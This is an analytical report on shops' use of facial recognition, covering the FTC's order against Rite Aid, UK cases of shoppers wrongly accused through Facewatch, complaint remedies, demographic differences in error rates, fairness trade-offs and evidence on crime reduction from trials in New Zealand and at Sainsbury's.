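A federal court approved the settlement on 26 February 2024, and the FTC issued its order on 5 March, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*. The order bans Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years and requires it to delete the pictures it had collected and any algorithms built from them.

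The FTC's *Decision and Order* also sets rules for any face recognition Rite Aid uses after the ban. The company would have to test the system before using it, and at least once a year afterwards, under conditions like those in its shops. The tests must verify matches with something other than the software, such as identity documents. This would catch errors that two employees comparing the same pair of photographs would miss.

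The company must record whether each alert was wrong and what staff did about it. At least once a month, it must review the watchlist and remove any picture that has caused two or more false alerts, falls below the quality standards or was added without a reasonable basis. It must also train staff every year, including on people's tendency to trust a machine, and stop anyone who breaks the rules from operating the system.

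Rite Aid must not use the system without good scientific evidence that the alerts are likely to be accurate. It must also switch the system off if the errors risk causing substantial harm and it cannot fix them in time.

The rule about two false alerts would have caught the Bronx entry, but perhaps not quickly. That entry was producing around 100 alerts a week or more, so even if staff had reported two bad matches on the first day, another 400 alerts could have gone out before a monthly review. An automatic suspension would be much faster. The rule also ignores the total number of alerts, so Rite Aid would have to remove a busy entry's picture even if 98 of its 100 alerts were correct. This seems tolerable if the shop has a better picture of the same person to replace it.

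The order depends heavily on staff filling in records, which Rite Aid's staff mostly failed to do. A retailer that copied these rules would have to enforce them, for example by withholding new alerts from a shop until the shop had recorded the outcomes of the old ones. That would annoy managers and could leave a shop without a warning about someone violent, so the retailer might exempt alerts about violence.

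Rite Aid must also give people written notice and answer their complaints. Complaints were less useful under its old system because the company did not tell customers about the cameras and instructed employees not to reveal them. A shopper thrown out because of a false alert could complain about the employee, but she might not know that software was involved. Even so, complaints helped alert Rite Aid that employees without authorisation or training were using the system.

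### How Ian Clayton found out

British shops usually put up signs about face recognition, so an accused customer knows that the shop uses it, but finding out what the system has recorded about him is harder.

When staff at a Home Bargains in Chester ordered Ian Clayton out in February 2026, he rang the number on the Facewatch poster. A recorded message said the company did not take calls and told him to send an email, according to SmarterArticles. *Shoppers Falsely Accused of Stealing by Stores Using AI Facial Recognition Tech* (Carroll, 2026) reports that Clayton could not get answers by phone or email. He learned of the false entry only after he made a subject access request, a formal demand for a copy of the data a company holds about the person asking.

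*Pensioner kicked out of shop after facial recognition technology wrongly identified him* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that Facewatch sent the man a photograph and an accusation that he had hidden goods in a bag and stolen them. After a review, the company told him that he should never have been on its system and permanently deleted his details. It said it had acted "promptly as soon as the matter was brought to our attention". That may be true of the review, but he first had to work out how to raise the matter with the company.

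Clayton also asked Home Bargains and the police for the CCTV footage, and wanted an apology from the shop. Home Bargains declined to comment to GB News, which published Donaldson's article. Clayton said he felt sick all that day and the next.

A subject access request is a poor substitute for a complaints procedure. People have to know that they can make one, and the law normally gives the company a month to reply. The request requires the company to send a copy of the data, but not to reconsider whether the accusation is true.

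Facewatch also has to check the identity of people who ask whether they are on its list. Warren Rajah, whom Sainsbury's staff mistook for somebody else, had to send the company his passport and a headshot to learn that he was not on it. Without such a check, anyone could find out whether a neighbour was a suspected thief. But it means that innocent people have to send the company a clear photo of their face soon after a bad experience with face recognition.

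A shop could often avoid this by giving the person a slip of paper with the time, the place and a reference number for the alert. Facewatch could then use the number to look up the alert without needing his passport. A slip would not have fully explained what happened to Rajah, since he had not set off an alert, but it would have led Facewatch to a picture of another man, which would have cleared Rajah at once.

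Many shoppers also don't know whom to ask. Facewatch presents itself as the data controller for its whole network, which means it takes legal responsibility for how the watchlist uses people's data. The shop remains responsible for how its staff behave. But a customer who has been thrown out doesn't know whether the watchlist or the staff were wrong. When Rajah asked Facewatch, it sent him back to Sainsbury's, according to GB News' *Sainsbury's shopper wrongly kicked out of store*.

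In October 2026 several people who said shops had wrongly accused them met the Labour MP Allison Gardner at the House of Commons. Tech Times UK's *'I Was Scared To Go Into a Shop'* (2026) reports that she asked whether one of the cases came from a glitch in the algorithm, a shop worker's honest mistake or something else. People at the meeting said the notices in shops did not give enough information to help in a dispute. TechRadar's reporter had visited a Sainsbury's in south London and found that the security staff knew little about how the system worked.

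### What a working remedy needs

The order against Rite Aid is stricter about complaints than anything Clayton met with.

| What an accused person needs | The Rite Aid order | Ian Clayton's experience |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | In writing, on enrolment and again when staff take harmful action over an alert, with exceptions for safety | Staff told him to leave the shop |
| The reason | A description of any incident behind the entry, and a copy of the picture on request | A photograph and an accusation, after he had contacted Facewatch |
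| Someone to contact | An email address, online form, postal address and phone number | A recorded message telling him to email |
| A deadline | 7 days to acknowledge a complaint and 30 more to answer it | Confirmation of the mistake only after a formal data request |

Notifying people as soon as they are added to a watchlist would do the most good. The Spectator Australia's *Has your local shop blacklisted you?* (2024) points out that British shops do not notify them. If Clayton had received a letter the day after somebody added him, he could have disputed it while the footage was still recent and before any guard approached him.

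Retailers can reasonably object that a letter might provoke someone who has already threatened staff, and the order allows for this. More often, the problem is that the shop doesn't know the suspect's name or address. Most of Rite Aid's entries had no name, so it would have had nowhere to send the letter. But a shop could hand over the notice when the person next comes in. For a suspected theft without violence, the first alert could lead to a quiet conversation and a printed explanation. Staff would ask the person to leave only on a later visit, if their appeal had failed or they hadn't appealed. A few thieves would get one more visit, but that seems fair if it gives innocent people a chance to answer.

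A deadline for answering complaints is useless if the evidence is gone by then. Rite Aid would have up to 37 days to answer a complaint, and many shops overwrite their CCTV footage after about a month. The retailer should therefore save the footage and the alert as soon as a complaint arrives. With Facewatch, if a customer takes a week to find the right email address, the record of his alert may already be gone.

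Every shop that received an alert about the man also needs a message saying that the accusation was false. Deleting his entry from Facewatch's database should stop new alerts, but a manager may still remember his face or have a printed picture of him. The man should get a copy of the message to show to any guard who recognises him.

Deletion is not enough for someone the software has confused with a listed person. Sara, the young woman whom Facewatch's software misidentified in Manchester, was not on the list, so the company had no accusation against her to delete. The software may flag her again as long as the other woman's picture stays on the list. To address this, the company would have to replace the picture with a clearer one, require a higher match score for that entry, or remove the entry. It could also store Sara's face with a note that she is somebody else, but only if she agreed,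 and she might well not want her face in the database.

Someone like Rajah needs a different remedy, because the entry and the match were both correct. The shop can only apologise, confirm in writing that he did nothing wrong, and find out why its staff picked him.

The Rite Aid order covers false accusations less well than false matches. When a customer complains, the company has to investigate whether the alert was inaccurate and whether staff responded properly. Byron Long's alert matched the right man, so checking the match alone would not show whether the accusation behind it was false. Under the order, Rite Aid would need a reasonable basis for an entry like his and would have to remove it if it had none, but the complaints procedure does not explicitly require the company to watch the original footage. Another retailer could close this gap by requiring whoever handles the complaint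 to review the original incident as well as the match.

Some false entries are deliberate. Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026) quotes a whistleblower, a former guard in a shop using Facewatch, who said that shops had put innocent people on watchlists for "malicious reasons". This is one person's account, but a guard with a grudge can add an innocent person using a clear photograph, and every later alert would count as a correct match. Only a complaint to somebody outside the shop is likely to expose the false entry.

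### Counting the people who were right

Nick Fisher of Facewatch told the Guardian that mistakes like Clayton's were "extremely rare", according to Carroll. A published count of upheld complaints would help people judge this claim, but it wouldn't settle it, because many people never complain.

The campaigners' figures have the same weakness. Big Brother Watch said in *Woman falsely accused of theft in a Home Bargains store* (2025) that more than 35 people had contacted it after false accusations by June 2025, and in May 2026 it said it had been in contact with 21 over the past year. These figures include only people who had heard of the group and contacted it, some of whom may be mistaken or lying about what happened. Others gave up before getting that far. Shoppers told the Guardian that Facewatch's complaints process was opaque, according to Retail Systems' *Retailers' AI facial recognition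 technology 'falsely accusing' shoppers of theft*.

A retailer with both outcome records and complaints can estimate how many cases it has missed, using a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose staff recorded 60 cases of approaching the wrong person, customers made 40 justified complaints, and 10 cases appear in both sets. Of the 60 people in the staff records, 10 complained, or one in six. If one in six of all wrongly approached people complained, the 40 complaints imply about 240 cases. The two sets together contain 90 of these, so the retailer has missed about 150.

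The estimate is likely to be low. Customers who argue loudly are probably more likely both to complain and to appear in the staff records, so the complaints and the records will overlap more than they would by chance. Still, 240 would be a much better number to publish than 40.

Handling complaints properly need not cost much. Applying the New Zealand trial's error rate to Facewatch's alerts suggests roughly 2,700 wrongful approaches a year. If all of these people complained, three or four employees could handle the resulting 11 or so complaints per working day, at two hours each. Guilty people would complain too, which might double or triple the work, but the team would still be small for a company that serves thousands of shops, and it could include someone to answer the phone.

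### Vouchers and settlements

Shops usually offer an apology and sometimes a small voucher. Sainsbury's apologised to Rajah and offered him £75. Long refused a £25 voucher from B&M.

Some shoppers have started legal action. Sara took Facewatch and Home Bargains to court in 2024. Biometric Update's *Facewatch, Met police face lawsuits after facial recognition misidentification* called her case the UK's first challenge to facial recognition surveillance, although a man in Cardiff had won an appeal over police cameras in 2020. A year after Sara's case, a 64-year-old woman began a legal complaint against the same two companies, after Home Bargains accused her of stealing paracetamol worth less than £1 and put her on the watchlist. Her daughter told the campaigners supporting her that her mother had been made to feel like a criminal, according to Big Brother Watch's *My mum is "scared to go shopping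 alone"* (2025).

The known payments over face recognition have come from public bodies, including Detroit's $300,000 settlement with Robert Williams. Biometric Update reports that a sheriff's office in Louisiana paid $200,000, without admitting fault, to Randal Reid, who had gone to jail because of a misidentification. The Metropolitan Police paid Shaun Thompson a settlement for stopping him near London Bridge, according to Big Brother Watch, which did not give the amount.

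Shops can also be ordered to pay large sums when their accusations lead to an arrest. In 2016 Walmart staff in Alabama stopped Lesleigh Nurse as she left with groceries. She said the self-checkout had frozen and she had paid, but the workers didn't believe her, and she was arrested. The criminal case against her was dismissed a year later. She sued, saying Walmart had also threatened her after the dismissal, and a jury awarded her $2.1 million, according to CBS News' *Woman falsely arrested for shoplifting at Walmart is awarded $2.1 million*. A judge or an appeal court can reduce or overturn a jury's award, so a company may end up paying less. The case did not involve face recognition, but a shop that called the police over a false match could face a similar claim.

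In Texas, Harvey Murphy sued after he was arrested for an armed robbery at a Sunglass Hut. Retail security staff, not the police, seem to have misidentified him first, according to Biometric Update's *Latest false arrest involving facial recognition in US sure to fuel backlash*. If a court accepts that, a retailer could be liable for the harm its face search led to, even though police made the arrest.

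Most people whom a shop wrongly ejects have a much weaker case for a large payment. Nobody detained them, and a British shop can generally ask a customer to leave without giving a reason, unless it is discriminating. Data protection law allows compensation for distress, but a lawyer may cost more than the claim is worth. A retailer can therefore make many small mistakes without paying much for any of them.

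Retailers could instead pay a fixed amount for every upheld complaint, as airlines do for long delays. At £500 each, 2,700 wrongful approaches a year would cost Facewatch's customers £1.35 million in total. Some people would make false claims, and shops might become more reluctant to admit mistakes, so an independent person would have to review the footage and decide disputed cases.

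## Measuring who bears the errors

To find out who bears the errors, a retailer has to compare how often it wrongly accuses customers in different groups, because the total can hide differences between them. Two supermarkets may each wrongly accuse 100 customers a year, one accusing customers at random and the other accusing mostly Black women. The comparison has to cover more than the accuracy of the software.

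### Four factors that multiply

The harm an innocent person can expect from a system in a year is the product of four numbers:

- how often she visits shops that use the system
- the false-alert rate for people like her
- the chance that staff act on a false alert about her
- the harm they cause when they act

The figures in this example are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Visits per person per year to shops with the system | 10 | 30 |
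| False alerts per 10,000 innocent visits | 1 | 3 |
| Share of false alerts that staff act on | 40% | 60% |
| Average harm from each wrongful accusation | £100 | £200 |

If each group has 100,000 people, staff will wrongly accuse 40 people in group A and 540 in group B. The harm comes to £4,000 for group A and £108,000 for group B. That is 27 times as much for group B, although no single factor differs more than threefold between the groups.

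Now suppose the retailer buys better software that raises 1 false alert per 10,000 innocent visits in both groups. Staff will wrongly accuse 180 people in group B instead of 540, which is a big improvement. But group B still suffers nine times as much harm as group A, and the supplier can truthfully say that its software treats both groups equally. (The same sum works for the users of AI agents that a monitor watches.)

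Better software may not equalise the second factor. Some innocent people set off alerts because a shop worker wrongly put them on the watchlist. If staff are quicker to suspect one group of theft, that group will have more false entries, and the software will flag those people even when it matches them correctly.

### Where Rite Aid put its cameras

The FTC's case against Rite Aid contains unusually good evidence about the first factor. About 80% of the chain's stores were in areas where White people were the largest racial or ethnic group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in other areas.

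Suppose Rite Aid had 1,000 stores and used face recognition in 100 of them. Of the 200 stores in areas where White people were not the largest group, 60 had it, or 30%. Of the 800 stores in other areas, 40 had it, or 5%. Stores in the first group were therefore six times as likely to have face recognition. The ratio would be the same for any number of stores with the same proportions.

The ratio for individual customers was probably smaller, because each area has a mixture of people. If 70% of customers were White in the first kind of area and 30% in the second, about 7% of White customers and 14% of other customers would have used a store with the system, a ratio of two rather than six. The 70% and 30% are invented, and the true ratio depends on how segregated the areas were.

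Rite Aid gave priority to stores in what it called "urban" areas and along public transport routes, and did not say it was choosing stores by race. Those stores may have had more theft, which would be a reasonable ground for putting cameras there. The FTC objected that the company never considered whether this policy would affect some racial groups more than others, though the calculation above takes only a few minutes.

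Foodstuffs North Island faced a similar complaint about its facial recognition trial in New Zealand. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori data ethicist, told Waatea News (*Facial recognition fails tech and ethics tests*, 2024) that the company was irresponsible to run the trial, especially in areas with many Māori and Pacific people. Anyone with the addresses of the 25 supermarkets in the trial could use census data to check how much the populations around them differed from those around the company's other shops.

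### False matches by race and sex

Rite Aid's alert records also suggest that its software was less accurate for some groups. Alerts with low similarity scores were more likely to be false. Alerts were significantly more likely to have low scores in areas where the largest group was Black or Asian than in areas where it was White. The same was true of alerts for watchlist entries with typically feminine names, compared with typically masculine ones.

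This evidence is indirect, because the cameras in some areas may have been worse, or a few bad pictures, like the one behind the Bronx entry, may have caused many of the low scores. But the company never tested whether its software was less accurate for some groups, so it could not offer a more innocent explanation.

In one case, the software matched a Black woman to a picture that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair", a mistake that is hard to attribute to a subtle resemblance. Staff called the police and asked the woman to leave before they realised the alert was false.

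NIST also publishes results by sex and region of birth, which it uses as a rough substitute for ethnicity. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test in which the software searches for visa-style photographs in a list of about 728,000 border photographs. NIST sets a single threshold for each algorithm so that 1 in 500 Eastern European women who are not on the list produce a false match.

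With one algorithm, the false-match rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women, so roughly 40% of East Asian women produced a false match. The rate for West African women was about 19 times the Eastern European rate. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. A shop's list is far shorter, so its false-alert rates should be much lower, but the gap between groups could still be large if the shop chose the first algorithm.

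The figures of 200 and 19 exaggerate how differently that algorithm treats East Asian and West African women. Most false matches are between people of the same sex and region, and the list contained about 94,000 East Asian women, 28,000 Eastern European women and only 11,000 West African women. An East Asian woman therefore had many more chances to match somebody. Per comparison, the error rate is about 60 times the Eastern European rate for East Asian women and 50 times for West African women. A shop with a different watchlist could have a higher rate of false matches for West African women than for East Asian women.

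Age also affects error rates. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation by the scientist who runs NIST's tests, shows that a 2023 algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, but only 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35.

These gaps appear even in good photographs. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* suggests that developers can cause them by training an algorithm on too few faces from a group. Grother's finding that some Chinese algorithms rarely confuse Chinese faces fits this explanation. Missed matches depend more on the photograph, which may, for example, underexpose dark skin. Better lighting at a shop's entrance may therefore help the software find Black people on the watchlist without protecting innocent Black customers from false matches.

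### The tests of British police software

The laboratory that tested Corsight's software also tested a Cognitec program that police use to search the Police National Database. It again used 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody images, but this time searched with still photographs. The table, from the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), shows how often a search for someone who was not in the database returned a face above the threshold. The last column shows how often the software found people who were in the database.

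| Threshold | White | Asian | Black | Black men | Black women | Listed people found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0% | 1.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 9.9% | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 6.2% | 38.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% | 99.8% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate for Black people was about 140 times the rate for White people. At 0.70 it was only about four times as high, but the lower threshold was worse for Black people, because half of their searches then produced a false match. If only the ratio is reported, a system can look fairer after becoming less accurate for everyone.

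The ratio of 140 is also unreliable. The 0.04% rate for White people probably reflects an error in a single search, and one or two more errors would have cut the ratio by half or more. The laboratory's conclusion that the groups differed is much better supported, because the rates for Black and Asian people are based on many more errors.

A false match in a police search mainly threatens the person in the database whose picture comes up, whereas in a shop it threatens the customer just filmed. The table gives rates for the people searched for, so these rates would be more directly relevant to a shop than to the police if the shop used this software with equally good pictures.

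The laboratory also calculated whose pictures would come up by mistake. At a threshold of 0.70, if police searched for equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women, 37% of the top wrong matches would be Black women. If the searches followed arrest figures, in which about 1% of people are Black women, the share would fall to 9%. That is still about nine times their share of the searches, but the drop shows why the laboratory said that whom police search for can matter more than the software's bias.

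Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer suspects. The extra leads disproportionately misidentified women, young people and ethnic minorities, although a detective who has somebody to check every result might reasonably want more leads.

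### Do the best algorithms solve the problem?

Suppliers reply that these gaps are now small in the best products. IDEMIA Public Security announced in August 2026 that NIST's latest results put it in the "Top Tier in Fairness" for false matches. The British government bought a replacement for the police database software and said the new algorithm had "no statistically significant" bias, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that the government still planned to test the algorithm the following year.

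The reply is partly right. NIST says some developers have addressed the problem since 2019. A retailer that switched from the worst algorithm described above to the better one would greatly reduce the gap. But IDEMIA's announcement gives no rates by group, and even a threefold gap means some customers get three false alerts for every one that others get. NIST says leading algorithms are very accurate, but their errors are generally still distributed unevenly.

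The Security Industry Association, a trade body for security companies, argues instead that the rates are too small to worry about. In *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, it cites an algorithm that wrongly matched 0.1% of pairs of Black women, ten times the rate for White men, and points out that no group's rate was higher than 0.1%.

This would be reassuring for software that unlocks a phone, which compares one face with one other, but a shop compares each customer with the whole watchlist. If the list includes 100 Black women, a Black customer who is a woman has about a 10% chance of setting off a false alert on each visit. For a White man and a list that includes 100 White men, the chance is 1%. A shop would raise the threshold to avoid so many alerts, but unless the gap also closed at the higher threshold, Black women would still get most of the false alerts.

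A test that finds no significant difference doesn't prove there is none. An earlier test of facial recognition software used by London's Metropolitan Police found only eight false matches at thresholds of 0.60 to 0.62, and no significant bias. At 0.58 and below, Black people had significantly more false matches than others, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. Some police live facial recognition systems use a threshold of 0.6, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science research office. Eight errors are too few to compare groups, because even if two equally large groups had the same true error rate, more than a quarter of the time chance would split eight errors six to two or more unevenly.

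At the strictest threshold in the table above, none of the 60 Black women in the test produced a false match. But by a standard statistical rule, the true share of Black women who would produce one could still be as high as 5%.

A retailer should therefore ask its supplier for the number of false matches in each group as well as the percentages, and for results at the threshold the retailer intends to use. It should also ask exactly which version of the algorithm it would be getting, since a supplier may sell an older version than the one it sent to NIST.

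### What staff do next

Much less is known about whether staff treat people differently after an alert. Rite Aid's employees did not record the outcome of about two thirds of their alerts, so the company could not have reliably compared how people were treated.

New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner noted that the software came from overseas and lacked training data for the local population. The Office could not be completely confident that the developers had dealt with bias, including against Māori and Pacific people, so it said shops must use human checks. Its summary of the trial gives the number of alerts and confirmed matches but does not break them down by ethnicity.

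One of the people staff mistook for somebody else was Te Ani Solomon, a Māori woman shopping at a New World supermarket in Rotorua on her birthday. Staff told her she had been trespassed, meaning formally banned from the shop. She said they were looking at a phone picture of a different Māori woman, who was wearing a cap, Waatea News reported. *Supermarket facial recognition trial* (Conchie, 2024) reports that the shop called the mistake a "genuine case of human error" and promised to apologise.

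Solomon took a discrimination claim to New Zealand's Human Rights Review Tribunal. She was still pursuing it in December 2024, according to RNZ's *Woman wrongly kicked out over Foodstuffs facial recognition fail says she'll keep* (2024). No decision appears to have been published since.

Her case shows that the human check can fail the people it was supposed to protect, but one case cannot show that it fails them more often than others. The nine known wrongful approaches would also be too few to show this, even if the shops had recorded everyone's ethnicity. Suppose a fifth of the shoppers were Māori, and so were four of the nine people approached. Chance alone would produce four or more Māori among the nine about one time in 12.

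The 534 alerts that staff did not confirm would be much more useful. If a third of them concerned Māori shoppers, the difference from a fifth would be very unlikely to be chance, provided most of the alerts were about different people. Comparing these alerts with the ones staff had acted on would then help the retailer tell whether the software was wrong about Māori shoppers more often, or staff were quicker to believe its alerts about them.

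Human checks may be weaker for minorities. Grother lists unfamiliar demographic groups, tiredness and time pressure among the conditions in which people do worst at comparing strangers' faces. If most of a shop's staff are White and its software most often mixes up Black women, the staff checking the alerts may be bad at catching those mistakes.

A retailer can test whether its staff make more false matches in some groups than in others without waiting for real accusations. It could show them 200 pairs of photos of similar-looking but different people, 50 pairs from each of four groups, and count how many pairs from each group they accept as a match. To find out whether staff are also quicker to confront some customers, it would have to record what they do after real alerts.

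A retailer may also be reluctant to record customers' ethnicity, which is sensitive data. The FTC found the differences at Rite Aid by using the areas around the stores and the names on the watchlist instead. These are crude substitutes, but the company could have used them to see that something needed checking.

The harm also differs from person to person, though nobody seems to have measured it. A customer with a car who is turned away from one pharmacy can drive to another, while someone who came by bus may go home without her medicine. Rite Aid evidently knew that some people on its watchlist needed prescriptions, because its instructions to staff included escorting the person to the pharmacy counter. It had also given priority to stores near public transport, where more customers were likely to depend on the bus.

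### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

Even with complete records, people may disagree about whether a system is fair. One retailer might want an alert to be equally reliable for every group, which means equal precision. Another might want innocent people in every group to face the same risk of being flagged, which means equal false-alert rates.

A well-known dispute over American courts was about this difference. ProPublica found that COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as White ones. The developer replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. In 2016 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that both could be true, and that such a conflict is unavoidable when the groups have different base rates. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result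 for risk scores, which holds except when base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

The proof for alerts needs only Bayes' rule. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and p the precision, rearranging the formula gives the false-alert rate f:

f = b / (1 − b) × (1 − p) / p × d

If two groups have the same precision and detection rate, their false-alert rates can differ only because their base rates differ. The group with the higher base rate must then have the higher false-alert rate.

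Suppose people on the watchlist make 0.1% of group A's visits and 0.2% of group B's. A system with 70% precision and a 90% detection rate in both groups will produce about 386 false alerts per million innocent visits in group A and 773 in group B. The table shows this case and two alternatives, with group A's figure first in each cell.

| What the shop makes equal | False alerts per million innocent visits | Precision | Detection rate |
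|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and detection | 386 and 773 | 70% and 70% | 90% and 90% |
| False-alert rate and detection | 386 and 386 | 70% and 82% | 90% and 90% |
| False-alert rate and precision | 386 and 386 | 70% and 70% | 90% and 45% |

The third option would require the shop to miss more than half of the listed visitors in group B, which few retailers would accept.

In the first option, an innocent person in group B is twice as likely to set off an alert because other people in her group are on the watchlist more often. In the second, her risk is the same as anyone else's, but an alert about somebody in group A is more likely to be wrong. Equal false-alert rates seem the better aim for a shop, since innocent customers are harmed by false alerts and can't change their group's base rate. The guard can deal with lower precision by checking every alert properly.

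To equalise the rates exactly, a shop might need a different threshold for each group, and the software would have to guess each customer's race to choose one. Many people would object to that, and it may be illegal. NIST instead recommends a single threshold strict enough for the group with the most false matches. In the test of the police software, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 cut Black women's false-match rate from 9.9% to zero. But the software then found 92% of listed people instead of 99%, and only 83% of listed Black men. For shoplifting, avoiding those false matches seems worth missing more of the listed people.

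### When records show where staff were looking

So far the base rates have been the true shares of visits made by people on the watchlist. But people are on the watchlist only because staff suspected them, and staff will suspect more people in a group they watch more closely.

Suppose groups A and B each make 100,000 visits a year and steal on 100 of them. Guards follow group B twice as closely, so they catch 40 of group B's thefts and only 20 of group A's. The shop's records therefore show twice as much theft by group B. If the manager then moves another guard to watch group B, next year's records will show an even bigger gap, although both groups still steal equally often.

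The watchlist makes this worse because it now has 40 people from group B and 20 from group A. False matches are mostly between people who look alike, so an innocent person in group B has about twice as many faces to be confused with. Even software that was equally accurate for every pair of faces would send about twice as many false alerts about group B. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) includes a group's presence on the watchlist and how often the system searches for its members among the factors that determine the group's false matches.

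It would also send about twice as many correct ones, if listed people in both groups came back equally often. Precision would therefore be nearly the same in both groups, as in the first row of the table above, and an auditor who compared only precision would find nothing wrong.

Something like this could have happened at Rite Aid, given where it put its cameras and how hard it pushed staff to enrol people. But the FTC's complaint gives no racial breakdown of the watchlist, so we can't tell how strong the effect was.

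It is hard to measure theft without this bias. A shop could review footage of randomly chosen visits, but if 1 visit in 1,000 involves theft, it would have to watch 10,000 visits to find about 10. Stock counts are more practical for deciding where to put cameras, because they include missing goods whether or not a guard was watching. They also include damage, missing deliveries and theft by employees, so a high loss does not prove that customers are stealing. Still, stock loss per visit is a better basis for choosing stores than the number of watchlist entries or an "urban" location.

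## Weighing the benefits against the harm: what regulators banned and allowed

New Zealand allows retailers to scan every customer's face if they follow strict rules, while Portland, Oregon, bans the practice. Where the law allows regulators to use judgement, they ask how serious the crime is, whether the system reduces it, whether something less intrusive would work, and whether the safeguards protect innocent customers well enough. A shop considering a system should ask the same questions.

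### Evidence that face recognition reduces crime

The best evidence comes from Foodstuffs North Island's 2024 trial, which the company paid an analytics firm, Scarlatti, to evaluate. Scarlatti estimated that face recognition had reduced serious harmful behaviour in the 25 trial supermarkets by 16%. This category covers assaults, verbal abuse and disorderly conduct. According to Foodstuffs North Island, the system prevented about 115 incidents. That is about one per supermarket every six or seven weeks, and it implies that there would have been roughly 720 incidents without the system.

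The system prevented about 13 serious incidents for each of the nine known wrongful approaches, though the shops kept poor records and may have missed others. At 10 to 20 face scans per visit, it prevented one incident for every 100,000 to 200,000 visits.

Foodstuffs North Island quotes Scarlatti's director, Adam Barker, as saying that about half of the reduction came from staff approaching repeat offenders, and the rest from offenders staying away. But those who stayed away may have offended at other shops instead. If all of them did, there would have been 115 fewer incidents at the trial supermarkets but only about 58 fewer overall. The overall reduction matters more to a regulator, and nobody seems to have measured it.

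The supermarkets kept the system after the trial. For the whole period up to the beginning of July 2026, Scarlatti estimates that it reduced serious harm by 13%, shoplifting by 23% and breaches of trespass notices by 31%, and prevented about 369 serious incidents. These figures include the trial, when the estimated reduction in serious harm was 16%, so the reduction since then must have been smaller than 13%, perhaps 12% if Scarlatti used the same method throughout. The deterrent effect may be fading, as it did in camera studies cited in Sagen's guest post for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties, but the estimates are too rough to distinguish 12% from 16%.

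The fall in trespass breaches is the most persuasive of the three results. The software detects banned people whom a guard would miss, so recorded breaches should have risen if banned people had kept coming as often as before. Staff could also have caused the fall by turning people away at the door without logging it, but busy staff probably did that before the trial too.

### Problems with the trial's comparison

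Foodstuffs planned to compare the 25 supermarkets with a similar number that did not use face recognition, according to a company statement published by Scoop, a New Zealand news site. Shops logged their own incidents.

The trial needed these control shops because crime was rising. Foodstuffs recorded 41% more incidents across its shops in July to September 2024 than a year earlier. For example, monthly incidents might rise from 100 to 110 in the trial shops and from 100 to 131 in the control shops. Incidents in the trial shops would then be 16% lower than if they had risen as fast as in the control shops.

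The control shops lost interest as the trial went on. Sagen, citing the regulator's full report, writes that they stopped reporting regularly, and that the trial became a non-random comparison of how outcomes changed over time. She argues that the trial therefore failed to show that face recognition was necessary or more effective than less intrusive measures.

Missing reports make the estimate less reliable, but they can understate the benefit as well as exaggerate it. If the control shops in the example had logged only 115 of their 131 incidents, the software would have seemed to reduce incidents by 4% instead of 16%. Scarlatti presumably tried to correct for the gaps, and its correction could be wrong in either direction.

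The lack of random selection is a bigger worry. If Foodstuffs chose supermarkets that had just had an unusually bad year, incidents there would probably have fallen somewhat even without the cameras. Consumer NZ had also found face recognition in 29 North Island supermarkets in November 2022, before the trial. The deputy privacy commissioner then asked Foodstuffs whether it had been recording how well the technology kept people safe, and said it apparently had not.

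Consumer NZ mainly objected to an earlier claim that face recognition had prevented 130 incidents of assault and abuse in the 25 trial shops. Foodstuffs had previously reported only 130 such incidents in six months across all 320 of its North Island shops. The company refused to share its data or say how many incidents it had expected in the trial shops.

The later figures partly resolve this objection. In 2025 Foodstuffs recorded 7,257 "harmful events" across all its shops, or about 14 per shop every seven months. This category includes robberies and trespass breaches as well as assault and abuse. Scarlatti's estimates imply about 29 serious incidents per trial shop over seven months, which is believable if these shops had more trouble than most and recorded it more carefully. But outsiders can't check this without the counts for each shop, which Foodstuffs could publish without identifying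 anybody.

The trial probably reduced harm, because two of the most likely problems, missing reports from the control shops and more careful logging in the trial shops, would make the benefit look smaller than it was. The true reduction could still be well above or below 16%.

### Sainsbury's 46%

Sainsbury's claims that incidents fell by 46%, which is twice Scarlatti's estimate for shoplifting and about three times its estimate for serious harm. The figure appears to come from the company's trial in two stores. With so few stores, the total can change a lot if police arrest one prolific thief or a manager stops logging minor thefts.

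A retailer also tends to try new security equipment in stores that have recently had many incidents. Suppose a store averages 20 incidents a month, with a range of 10 to 30. If head office installs cameras after a month with 30, the next month will probably have about 20, a fall of a third, even if the cameras have no effect. A comparison with similar stores would reveal this, but Sainsbury's does not seem to have published one.

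Face recognition also cannot flag first-time offenders. Repeat offenders committed 58% of recorded incidents in the Foodstuffs shops that use it. If the share is similar at Sainsbury's, the system would have to prevent about four in five offences by repeat offenders to achieve a 46% fall, unless it also deterred first-time thieves. That is possible, but the Foodstuffs estimates are a safer guide to what other retailers should expect.

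Sainsbury's could test its claim cheaply as it adds the system to up to 150 more stores. It could choose at random which stores get the cameras first, then compare them with the stores still waiting.

### Whether something less intrusive would do

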